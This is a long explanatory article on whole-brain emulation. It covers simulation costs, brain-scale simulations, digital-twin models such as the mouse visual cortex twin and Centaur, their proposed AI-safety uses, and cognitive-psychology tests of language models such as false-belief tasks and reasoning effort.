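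If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, 20,000 of them cost $40,000 an hour and 37,500 cost $75,000. Running the smaller system for a year would cost about $350 million. Even at its maximum speed of 4.5 times real time, an hour of the emulated person's thinking would cost about $9,000, whereas an hour of a highly paid professional's time might cost $200. These figures exclude the cost of scanning the brain and fitting the model to data. Zanichelli and colleagues didn't estimate the computing needed for fitting because it varies too much with the model and the data.

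### The largest simulations so far

*Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* describes a 2019 simulation of a sheet of 6 billion neurons, equivalent to more than a third of the human cortex. Later simulations have had as many neurons as a human brain.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain, Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Simplified | 14,012 GPUs |
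| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | 145,728 computing nodes |
| CerebroSim on LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 18,432 computing nodes |

The Digital Brain ran at about 1/120 of real-time speed, so the roughly five minutes of brain activity it simulated would have taken about ten hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, one emulated hour at that speed would cost $3.4 million. Schons blames the slow speed mainly on communication between chips. The model also had only about 600 synapses per neuron, a tenth to a fifth of the number in a real brain. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that the model didn't store these synapses individually.

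Golosio and colleagues do store each synapse. They ran networks on up to 1,024 GPUs and estimate that, with their method, the European supercomputer JUPITER could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex. But even much smaller networks run slowly. Their model of 32 visual areas of a monkey's cortex, with only 4 million neurons, ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs.

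The mouse-cortex simulation is much smaller than the Digital Brain but far more detailed. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, and took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation, worked on the model and told the site that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time. He also thinks a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. The mouse model has no plasticity or neuromodulation, and its sensory input is crude. Arkhipov warned that a model isn't necessarily "complete or accurate" just because a supercomputer can run it.

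That warning applies even more to the human-sized simulations, because nobody has a human connectome to put into them. The Fudan team estimated the wiring from a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of one of its own members. Feng and colleagues also started from MRI. They divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks, gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter, and connected neurons at random, with probabilities based on the estimated links between blocks. CerebroSim has about as many synapses as a human brain, but none of them is copied from a real brain.

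Random wiring also makes the memory problem easier. CerebroSim can recreate a synapse when needed, rather than store it, by running the same random-number generator from the same starting point. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. Recreating synapses wouldn't work for an emulation of a real brain, because no random-number generator could reproduce wiring that depends on a person's life. An emulation would have to store its measured connections, so CerebroSim's memory savings are a poor guide to how much memory it would need.

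Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they thought biologists knew too little about it to set its values across a whole brain. Firing was more irregular and clustered in their epileptic version of the model than in the healthy one. They acknowledge an apparent mismatch between simulations of this type and real brain scans. CerebroSim is therefore good evidence that computers can simulate a network the size of a human brain, but very weak evidence that anyone can emulate a human brain.

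### Estimated costs and dates

Schons points out that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, enough for several worms, yet nobody has a convincing digital worm. Researchers lack enough data to set the models' parameters, and most of Schons's cost estimates are for collecting it.

| Target | Cost | Date | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval fish's | About $100 million | Three to eight years from early 2026 | Not given |
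| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Up to ten times the cost and ten years later |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Up to ten times the cost and 20 to 50 years later |

The mouse and human estimates are for generic brains, and they assume that the small-brain project succeeds. The human estimate already assumes that equipment prices will fall. Schons calculates that a first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices.

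The costs are easier to check than the dates. Zanichelli and colleagues have published a calculator, the Guesstimator, that works out a project's cost from its parts. Anyone can choose a species and an imaging method, inspect each formula and change the assumptions. The calculation of how many chips an emulation needs can be checked in the same way. Schons bases the date for small brains on dozens of conversations with experts and on guesses informed by technological trends, and calls the human date a number to "hazard".

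In May 2026 the Allen Institute also estimated three to eight years for flies and zebrafish and "a few decades" for humans. Its article is about the 2025 report, which Schons led and Arkhipov co-wrote, so these estimates are not independent support.

In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends*, Igarashi (2025) extrapolated progress in supercomputers, cell classification, connectomics and activity recording. He estimated that simulation at the level of cells would be possible in about 2034 for a mouse brain, 2044 for a marmoset brain and some time after 2044 for a human brain. Such simulations need not be faithful copies. CerebroSim has already reached the human milestone in number of neurons and synapses, so the later date makes sense only for a model built from much better data.

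Neuroscientists are more pessimistic. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, their median date for emulating a human brain was 2125. People who work on emulation know its tools better than most of those respondents, but they are probably also more optimistic about it than average. Schons's estimate of the late 2040s is therefore best read as a date for a well-funded programme that meets few surprises.

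### What could change the dates

Money could make a large difference because the field is so small. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, about 500 people work directly on emulation, and neighbouring fields probably add fewer than 5,000. They argue that university laboratories are poorly suited to large, coordinated engineering projects, and recommend start-ups and focused research organisations (non-profits set up to build one particular tool or dataset). But new findings about the brain could delay emulation. Schons gives the example of discovering that modellers need hundreds of molecular labels, rather than a few, to predict a neuron's activity.

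AI that automates research could bring the dates forward, though experts disagree about how much. Jain and Lichtman, who have both worked on major brain-mapping projects, argue that AI will drive much of the further progress in mapping brains and make better predictive models of circuits possible. Google's AI software has already cut the human work of tracing neurons about 80-fold.

Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across the whole process. Emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of which require people to handle tissue with skills that take years to learn. Chemistry and physics determine how long some steps take, however good the software is. Suppose a 20-year programme needs 12 years of analysis, programming and planning and 8 years of laboratory work. If AI made the first part ten times faster, the programme would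 still take more than nine years.

This argument is sound for steps that must happen in sequence. Neurons grown in a dish, for example, need one to three months to mature before anyone can use them to study update rules. But a lot of laboratory work is slow only because microscopes and trained people are scarce. More money could buy the microscopes, and AI-controlled robots might do some of the handling. Schons's margins of error allow only for later dates, which looks too cautious if AI comes to do most of the research.

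## Training models on brain and behaviour data as a cheaper substitute

Scanning a human brain and running the copy would cost billions of dollars, so some researchers instead record a person's brain activity or choices and train an artificial neural network to predict those recordings. If this works, the network is a simulation rather than an emulation, because only its outputs have to match, and its parts don't have to correspond to neurons or synapses.

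Developers often call such a model a "digital twin". IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses the term in a much stricter sense, for a copy of a single brain that can still learn and adapt like the original, which no current twin can do.

### A digital twin of the mouse visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a network to predict how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to video. They showed videos to awake mice on a treadmill, with their heads held still, and recorded the neurons with calcium imaging. The main training data came from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice and more than 900 minutes of video.

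The network has four parts. One uses eye tracking to work out what the mouse could see, and another uses its running and pupil size to estimate how alert it was. A large "core" combines this information and extracts visual features from the film. A "readout" then predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of 512 features at one place in the image. Training adjusts all four parts to reduce a loss, which for each neuron at each moment is

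p − r log p

where r is the recorded response and p is the prediction. If r is 2, a prediction of 2 gives a loss of 0.61 and a prediction of 4 gives 1.23.

Wang and colleagues then froze the core and fitted the other parts to four new mice. They scored each model by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation the noise in the recordings would allow. Models with the shared core reached a median score above 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of training data from each new mouse, while networks trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. A score of 0.65 is good for this field, but it means the predictions account for only about 42% of the explainable variation (0.65² ≈ 0.42).

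The twin was trained only on natural video, but it could also predict responses to still photographs, flashing dots and drifting striped patches. For the striped patches, it scored above 0.55 with data from a new mouse watching just 16 minutes of video. The twin also reproduced the angle of lines or edges to which each neuron responds most strongly. Among the 11% of neurons most selective for angle, the median error was 4 degrees.

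The readout weights contained some information about anatomy. A simple classifier using only those weights identified which of 11 types a neuron belonged to with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% by chance.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only parts of the visual system, in mice that were passively watching. The model is also limited because its neurons don't connect to each other, so deleting one doesn't change the predictions for the others, whereas silencing a real neuron affects the neurons it connects to. Each neuron also needs its own readout weights, so the model can't predict the activity of a neuron that nobody has recorded. Experimenters can record thousands of neurons in a mouse, but they can't do this across a human brain.

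### Models of human brain scans

Most human models rely on scanners outside the skull. In March 2026, Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* presented a network that predicts the brain's response to complex stimuli. In November, an international team announced digital twins of 6,986 people from 16 countries. The team modelled each brain as 90 connected regions and adjusted the equations until the model's signals resembled that person's scan at rest, according to 张 (2026), in *覆盖十六个国家十八岁至百岁参与者，近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建*. The twins of people with dementia differed from those of healthy people, and the difference was largest in frontotemporal degeneration. The team has yet to test whether a twin can predict how the person's brain will change over time or after treatment.

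Stanford University announced a much more intensive project, the Stanford Digital Brain Project, on 2 November 2026. It plans to collect about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Private donors are funding it, and Stanford hasn't disclosed the amount. The project has no results yet. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reported that in mid-November the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

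The team will use an MRI machine, which can locate brain activity to about a millimetre but is slow, and a helmet that senses magnetic fields, which can follow activity by the millisecond but locates it poorly. In the first of ten rounds of experiments, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. They will do this in one scanner and then the other, so the model will have to combine recordings from two separate occasions.

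Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out plans to test the model on conditions left out of training, on other groups' data and against simpler models. It also proposes that a model trained to match both kinds of scan, as well as behaviour, will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can, at a level comparable to electrodes inside the brain.

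That hypothesis is the most doubtful part of the plan. Researchers have mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex containing about 16,000 neurons, and a huge number of firing patterns in that volume could produce the same scan. Matching behaviour as well would rule out some of these patterns, but probably not enough. The fly vision networks described earlier had identical wiring and almost identical skill, yet they gave different predictions of what single neurons do. Stanford's team could check the hypothesis against recordings from patients who already have electrodes in their brains.

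The team also wants to predict where to stimulate a diseased brain to make it healthier. They can make a prediction from scans of undisturbed brains, but they can test it only by stimulating a brain.

### Centaur, a model of human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, left the brain out and trained a model on behaviour alone. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including each participant's choices and what followed from them. The dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then used it to fine-tune Llama, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and called the result Centaur. The loss is

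−(1/N) Σ log P(choice | instructions and everything so far)

where N is the number of choices. It falls when Centaur gives a higher probability to what the person actually chose. Guessing between two equally likely options gives 0.69. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the original Llama and with specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
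|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new type of task | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

In the first test, Centaur's loss of 0.44 means that it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur did better than these models in all but one experiment.

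Centaur had one advantage in this comparison. It could adapt to each participant using their earlier choices, while Binz and colleagues gave each specialised model a single set of parameters for all participants. Some of Centaur's lead may come from adapting to individuals rather than from a better account of how people think.

Binz and colleagues also let Centaur make its own choices and fed them back into it. In a gambling task it scored an average of 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8, and it explored uncertain options about as much as people did. It predicted people with 64% accuracy but an artificial player with only 35%, so its training had made it specific to human behaviour.

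Centaur's internal activity also predicted brain scans better than Llama's did, although it had never trained on scans. The improvement was clear for people doing a decision task but barely detectable for people reading sentences.

### Does Centaur explain anything about thinking?

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Their critics mainly argue that it may predict choices for the wrong reasons, and that predicting choices doesn't explain them anyway.

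In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models came from patterns in people's earlier choices. Centaur beat these models even without a description of the task, but it did worse than them on some tasks when it wasn't given the earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks where Centaur had done best. When they deleted the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. It also beat them on all four when the instructions were replaced with an order to answer "J" every time, although a model following that order would have answered only "J". When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the list of choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four.

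The last result is the most telling. In the other two conditions, the remaining text still described what the person saw and won, so Centaur could have inferred the task from it. With only a list of key presses, it could use only habits such as repeating or alternating. Those habits are real human behaviour, so using them is legitimate, but the experiments were designed to study something else. Liu and Ding also found that Centaur did significantly better with the full text, so it doesn't rely on habits alone.

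Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that nothing in the model reflects the basic limits of human thought, and that simple changes to an experiment make it behave in wildly implausible ways. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike a person's. Critics told Science (2025) that it could recall more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped predict how long people took to make it. This is compatible with the criticism, because a model can help predict human response times without having human limits itself.

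*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that a theory of the mind has to rule some things out. For example, no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but a model like Centaur could be trained on data with that pattern and would probably fit the data well. Orr and colleagues also point out that the finished model is frozen, so it can't learn as a person does, and that it has thousands of times more parameters than there are choices in the data. The parameter comparison is somewhat unfair, because fine-tuning trained additional parameters equal to only 0.15% of Llama's, or about ten per choice. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't.

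The best reply comes from a case study by Binz and colleagues, who used data from people choosing between two products, each rated by four experts who differed in reliability. An AI model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In all of them, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised formula that blended the two strategies fitted the data as well as Centaur did (71.7 against 72.5, on a measure where lower is better).

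The critics are right that Centaur isn't itself an explanation. In the case study, the explanation was a short, readable formula, and researchers used Centaur to find which choices were predictable but still needed explaining. This is useful to psychologists, but it gives no reason to think that Centaur makes decisions the way people do.

### Proposed uses for AI safety

In 2024, Mineault and colleagues proposed several ways that models trained on brain data might make AI safer. Three of them depend closely on the kinds of model described above.

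Mineault and colleagues' first idea is to make AI more robust. People recognise a stop sign with a few stickers on it, but small changes to an image can fool an artificial vision system. They suggest building a digital twin of a sensory system, working out what makes it robust and adding that to AI systems. The mouse twin is a good start on the first step. Its success with unfamiliar images is encouraging, but Wang and colleagues tested how well it predicts neurons' activity, not whether an AI system built from it would be harder to fool.

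Another proposal is to learn the brain's reward signals, meaning whatever it treats as worth pursuing, and use them to specify an AI system's goals. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers people's goals from their choices. This is difficult because people make mistakes. If someone on a diet eats cake, they may value cake more than health, or they may value health more but have given in to temptation. Both explanations fit the choice, but an AI system that acted on the wrong one would pursue the wrong goal. Centaur avoids this problem only because it predicts choices without inferring the goals behind them.

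The third proposal is a low-fidelity emulation, which Mineault and colleagues call an embodied digital twin. Developers would train a network on both brain activity and behaviour, then let it control a virtual body. Stanford's project would supply some of the data for a human version, though people lying in a scanner can't move much.

Mineault and colleagues recommend copying selected human strengths, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate, rather than copying people wholesale, because people are biased and fight wars. This is sensible, but it gives up the main attraction of emulation, which is that nobody has to identify the parts of the brain that make a person decent. Developers who copy selectively have to show that they chose the right parts.

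### What training puts in the gaps

An emulation project could also use training to fill in whatever its scans left out. Suppose a team has an accurate wiring diagram and good models of how neurons fire, but doesn't know the update rules that let the brain learn. It could train a network to supply the missing rules and keep whichever version learns best. The model might behave like the original person for the first few minutes. But each new experience would change it differently from how it would have changed the person's brain, and after a year its character could be quite different.

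The safety case for emulation is that the copy inherits a person's values along with the mechanisms that produce them. The main objection to training a model on brain and behaviour data instead is that each trained part is there because it was useful for the training goal, and many non-human mechanisms could be equally useful. It is also much easier to measure whether a model performs well than whether it does so for human reasons.

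Evidence from existing models supports the objection. The fly vision networks learned the same task in different ways, and Centaur predicted some choices without information about what the choices involved. A model's values could go wrong in the same way. One model might keep promises because it represents the harm that breaking them would do, and another because people in its training data usually kept them. They would behave identically until a situation the data didn't cover made breaking a promise easy and profitable.

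How much this matters depends on which gap modellers are filling. If they estimate a neuron's electrical resistance by fitting recordings from human neurons, the result may be slightly wrong, but human biology still constrains it. Human biology barely constrains learning rules that are trained on task performance. A project that wants to claim its emulation inherited human values should fill gaps with measurements from brains wherever it can, and report which parts it trained on tasks.

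### When an imitation is good enough

Many uses don't require inherited values. The mouse twin lets researchers run new visual experiments after the mouse has died, and they can check the most interesting predictions in other animals. Psychologists could use Centaur to try out a study design before recruiting anyone. A model of one person's preferences might draft routine replies for that person to approve. In each case the model does a narrow job and someone can catch its mistakes.

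An imitation that acts alone, for a long time and in new situations needs stronger evidence. Ordinary test scores can't provide it, because models that work differently can have the same score. Looking for cases where the models disagree is more informative, an approach the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte discusses in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026).

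To check whether an imitation has captured a person's values, testers could train several imitations that predict the person's recorded choices equally well, then search for dilemmas on which they give different answers. They would put those dilemmas to the person and see which imitation, if any, was right. They could also keep a dilemma's wording and the history of earlier choices the same but change who would be harmed. If the person's answer changes and the imitation's doesn't, the imitation has been relying on the wrong information. Finally, they could give the person and the imitation the same new experiences for several months and test them again. An imitation that passes only the first two tests might be suitable for short consultations, restarted from the same state each time. One that has to keep learning while it works should pass all three.

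These tests require the original person to be alive and willing to take part. They also can't cover every situation, so passing them would make it more plausible that the model is a good imitation, but wouldn't prove that its values are human.

### Compressing a finished emulation

Training could also be useful after someone has built a faithful emulation. Running one on 20,000 chips would cost about $9,000 for each hour of its thinking, so its owners would want a cheaper version. They could use distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the responses of a larger "teacher", in this case the emulation.

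An emulation would be a much better source of training data than a living person. Its operators could record every simulated neuron, restart it from the same state and see how it responds to thousands of different questions. The student model could then learn to match the emulation's internal activity as well as its answers. At $9,000 an hour, it would cost about $126 million to collect 14,000 hours of such data, the amount Stanford hopes to collect.

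The student would still have much less room for memories. A network the size of Llama, with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each, can hold about 1.1 × 10¹² bits. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would hold about 90 times as much even if each synapse stored only one bit. Much of that may be redundant, but the student would probably lose many rarely used memories. Like a model trained on someone's diary, it might generate false ones in their place.

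Long-term behaviour would be the hardest thing to preserve, partly because errors accumulate. Suppose the student makes a choice that the person would never make only once in every 1,000 decisions. After 1,000 decisions, the chance that it has made no such choice is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

After 7,000 decisions, the chance that the student model has made no errors is less than 0.1%. Many of these errors would be harmless, and people also act out of character and recover. But some errors, such as starting a quarrel or forming a false belief, change what happens next, and the student then faces situations that its training didn't cover.

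The problem is worse because people change as they learn. A person's values may shift after a bereavement, a new job or ten years of marriage, and a student can learn the effects of such events only if its training data include them. A frozen emulation couldn't provide these data. Running an emulation through ten years of life would cost about $790 million and take more than two years, even at 4.5 times real time, and would show only one of the many lives the person might have led.

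Developers could avoid some of this by keeping the emulation's update rules in the student and compressing only the fast processing, such as vision and hearing. This processing changes less in adults and is easier to check in short tests. This would save less, but the student would still learn from experience by rules copied from a human brain.

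## Using cognitive psychology to test artificial minds

Cognitive psychologists can't observe thought directly, so they design experiments to infer mental processes from behaviour. Researchers now use many of these experiments on language models, in a field often called machine psychology.

### Inferring a hidden process from behaviour

Psychologists often change one feature of a task to see whether behaviour changes. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". They must pick the two cards that could prove the rule false, the vowel and the odd number. Most people find this hard, but they do better when the rule is about something familiar, such as a minimum age for drinking. Both versions have the same logic, so people can't be relying only on general rules of logic. *Language models, like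 humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports the same advantage for realistic rules in several older models, including GPT-3.5.

Response times are another clue. In the Stroop test, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. They are slower when the word "red" is printed in green, which suggests they read the word even while trying to ignore it.

Mistakes can be more informative than correct answers, because many different methods can lead to the same correct answer. Suppose a colony doubles in size every day and takes 60 days to fill its space. It fills half the space after 59 days, but many people asked when this happens say 30. That error suggests they halved 60 without working through the doubling.

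Brain injuries provide evidence about which mental processes are separate. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form new long-term memories but could still repeat a short list of digits. A single system could still support both abilities, since forming long-term memories might be harder and so suffer first from any damage. But psychologists later studied a patient, K.F., who could reliably repeat only one or two digits yet learned new material normally. Opposite patterns like these, called a double dissociation, are difficult to explain if both abilities depend on a single system. This reasoning depends on the assumption that an injury removes one part of the mind and leaves the rest working as before, although brains can reorganise after damage.

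The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the problem a brain is solving, the algorithm it uses and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. Mineault and colleagues apply this distinction to AI safety. Behaviour is good evidence of which problem a system is solving and weaker evidence of its algorithm. It reveals very little about the machinery, so researchers also need to test an emulation's neural activity.

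### What carries over to language models and emulations

| Method | Language model | Emulation of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled variation | Works if the test items are new to the model | Works as it does for people |
| Response times | Seconds depend on the hardware, so researchers count words of reasoning instead | Works if testers measure simulated time |
| Characteristic errors | Weak evidence, because the training text contains human errors and explanations of them | Strong evidence, especially for errors peculiar to the original person |
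| Double dissociation | Researchers can alter internal parts, but these don't correspond to brain regions | Testers can silence a region, compare the effects with those of a similar brain injury, then restore it |
| Questionnaires | Need checking against behaviour | Should work about as well as they did for the original |

A model's results on clinical tests need careful interpretation. *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools* reports how GPT-3.5 performed on an Italian battery of tests for frontal lobe function. The model did poorly at planning, recognising absurdities and understanding other people's intentions. A neuropsychologist who saw these results in a patient might suspect frontal damage. GPT-3.5 has no frontal lobes, so its scores describe what it could do but don't identify the cause of its failures. In an emulation, the same scores could indicate that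 a brain region was copied badly.

### Early experiments on language models

Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz helped establish the field in 2023 with *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*. GPT-3 did well on many standard problems, but small changes to the wording could make its answers badly wrong.

Many other early studies tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. In the false-belief task, which psychologists first gave to children, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, then someone else moves it. To say where the character will look for it, a child has to keep the character's belief separate from the facts.

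Language models may have read the standard false-belief story many times, along with its answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Michal Kosinski tried to avoid this problem by having an assistant who didn't know the study's hypothesis write forty new tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman then made small changes that removed the false belief. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the character would expect chocolate, but it often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent and the character could see the popcorn. To rule out memorised patterns, testers therefore have to change the situation as well as the characters and objects, so that a memorised pattern gives the wrong answer.

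Human-like mistakes soon stopped being a sign of human-like thinking in language models. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reports tests with 150 puzzles like the one about the growing colony. Early models mostly gave answers that no person would give, such as "a lot". Larger models began to make the tempting error that people make, but ChatGPT largely avoided it.

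### False-belief tests in 2026

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave false-belief stories to 41 open-weight models. They chose open models partly because outsiders can rarely check whether a closed model's training data included the test items. They wrote 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, varying whether the character saw the object move, which location the story mentioned first and last, and whether the final sentence used a verb such as "thinks". They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two locations.

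Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to what the character knew. The best were right 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing. Larger models did better, and all 41 were far smaller than today's leading systems, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. They do show that some sensitivity to beliefs can come from patterns in text alone.

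In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside two models to see how they solved theory-of-mind tasks. They studied attention heads, small components that move information from one part of a text to another. Using pairs of matching stories, they recorded one head's output while the model read the first story, substituted it while the model read the second, and measured how far the model's answer shifted.

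Some pairs of stories differed only in whether the character's belief was out of date, and others only in the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers of heads, the heads that mattered for outdated beliefs were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that mattered for retrieving the answer were in layers 36 to 46. Only five heads were in both groups. When both features changed at once, adding the two sets of effects predicted the result almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98). This is about as close to a double dissociation as experiments on language models have come, and the experimenters could choose exactly which part to alter, unlike researchers who study stroke patients.

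Much the same heads detected outdated beliefs, photographs taken before an object moved, and copied lists in computer programs that kept their old values after the original changed. When Sahin and colleagues took the internal signal for "out of date" from the photograph problems and added it to belief problems, it shifted the answers slightly more than the signal from belief problems did. In people, a region near the right temple and ear usually responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, although some neuroscientists dispute how specialised it is. A person and a model can therefore pass the same task with different internal organisation. Sahin and colleagues used only simple stories and don't rule out other circuits that deal specifically with beliefs.

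Models can also fail when the stories become less regular. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 study that searched for difficult combinations of people entering, leaving, talking and moving objects. On these stories, accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Defenders of the models can reply that adults sometimes fail reworded versions too, so a fair comparison would give people the same difficult stories. Failure also doesn't always mean that a model lacks the ability. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* suggests that GPT models may be able to infer mental states but not do so spontaneously when they are uncertain.

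### Strategy games and equal scores

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested models as players in a game rather than as observers of a story. In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. A person or a model played the employee against a computer opponent that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect.

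Prompting three of the models to predict the employer's move before choosing raised the average earnings per round of all three.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to predict first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |

GPT-4.1 with this prompt and GPT-5 without it each earned about as much as the 67 human players. But accurate prediction can't explain the gains for Gemini and DeepSeek. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models switch. Someone who saw only the earnings could easily conclude that all three had learned to predict their opponent.

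Sohail and colleagues therefore analysed the sequence of choices. They compared several mathematical models of a player. In one, the player learns only from their own rewards. In another, the player also tracks what the opponent has done, and in a third, the player anticipates how their own move will influence the opponent. The third fitted the human choices best. Language models also showed signs of this kind of reasoning, though these varied greatly from one language model to another. In a rock-paper-scissors game, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to suit the opponent and did better than people. This method is more informative than a score, but it can only identify the best of the explanations that researchers supply.

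### Thinking time

Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes an experiment by Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, who gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem. They timed the people and counted the tokens, or chunks of text, in the models' reasoning. The models tended to write longer reasoning for problems that took people longer.

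*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the length of the reasoning correlated with people's times at 0.97 across types of problem, but at an average of 0.57 across problems of the same type. The 0.97 comes from only seven data points, and many systems would find arithmetic quicker than abstract visual puzzles. Comparing problems of the same type is a harder test, and there the length of the reasoning accounted for about a third of the variation in people's times (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

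Critics objected that models write long chains of reasoning even for "2 + 2", that the written reasoning may not reflect the real computation, and that two systems can find similar problems difficult without sharing a mechanism. De Varda's group replied that the match is robust, but that it concerns how effort should vary with a problem's demands, not the algorithm used to solve the problem.

Hu and Wang then tested two models at three settings for reasoning effort. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the type of arithmetic problem that people found harder. Carrying a digit reliably slowed people when problems used numerals but not when they used words, and the larger model showed the same difference. This is good evidence that models do not simply pad their answers. Hu and Wang also found that the match with people held when the effort setting changed, but this result is weaker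 because the setting barely altered the length of the reasoning in arithmetic.

The match between human and model effort also depends on the task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a match when people and models looked for the best explanation of evidence, but *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match for made-up words. Training can weaken the match too. Hu and Wang cite an experiment in which smaller models learned to imitate a reasoning model's written steps, and the average correlation with the time people took fell from 0.64 to 0.34. Anyone who compresses an emulation into a smaller model should therefore check its pattern of effort as well as its answers.

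Comparing confidence can reveal differences between people and language models that comparing accuracy would miss. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* reports that GPT-4 was more accurate than people and, like them, did worst on open-ended questions. People became less confident as the questions got harder, but GPT-4 remained highly confident.

Researchers disagree sharply about what such matches mean, as a dispute over GPT-4o shows. People who freely choose to write an essay often shift their opinions towards what they wrote, an effect psychologists attribute to discomfort at being inconsistent. Lehr and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4o. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) objected in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that earlier text always shapes a model's later text, so nothing like human discomfort is needed to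 explain the result. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they had claimed only that the model mimics the human pattern, and offered new data. That narrower claim is less open to dispute, but it gives no reason to think that the underlying process is human.

### Personality questionnaires

Questionnaires are easy to give to a language model, but the scores may not measure what they do in people. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality test, along with other tests of personality and risk-taking. About half the personality items were worded in reverse. For anxiety, for example, "I keep my cool" reverses "I worry about things".

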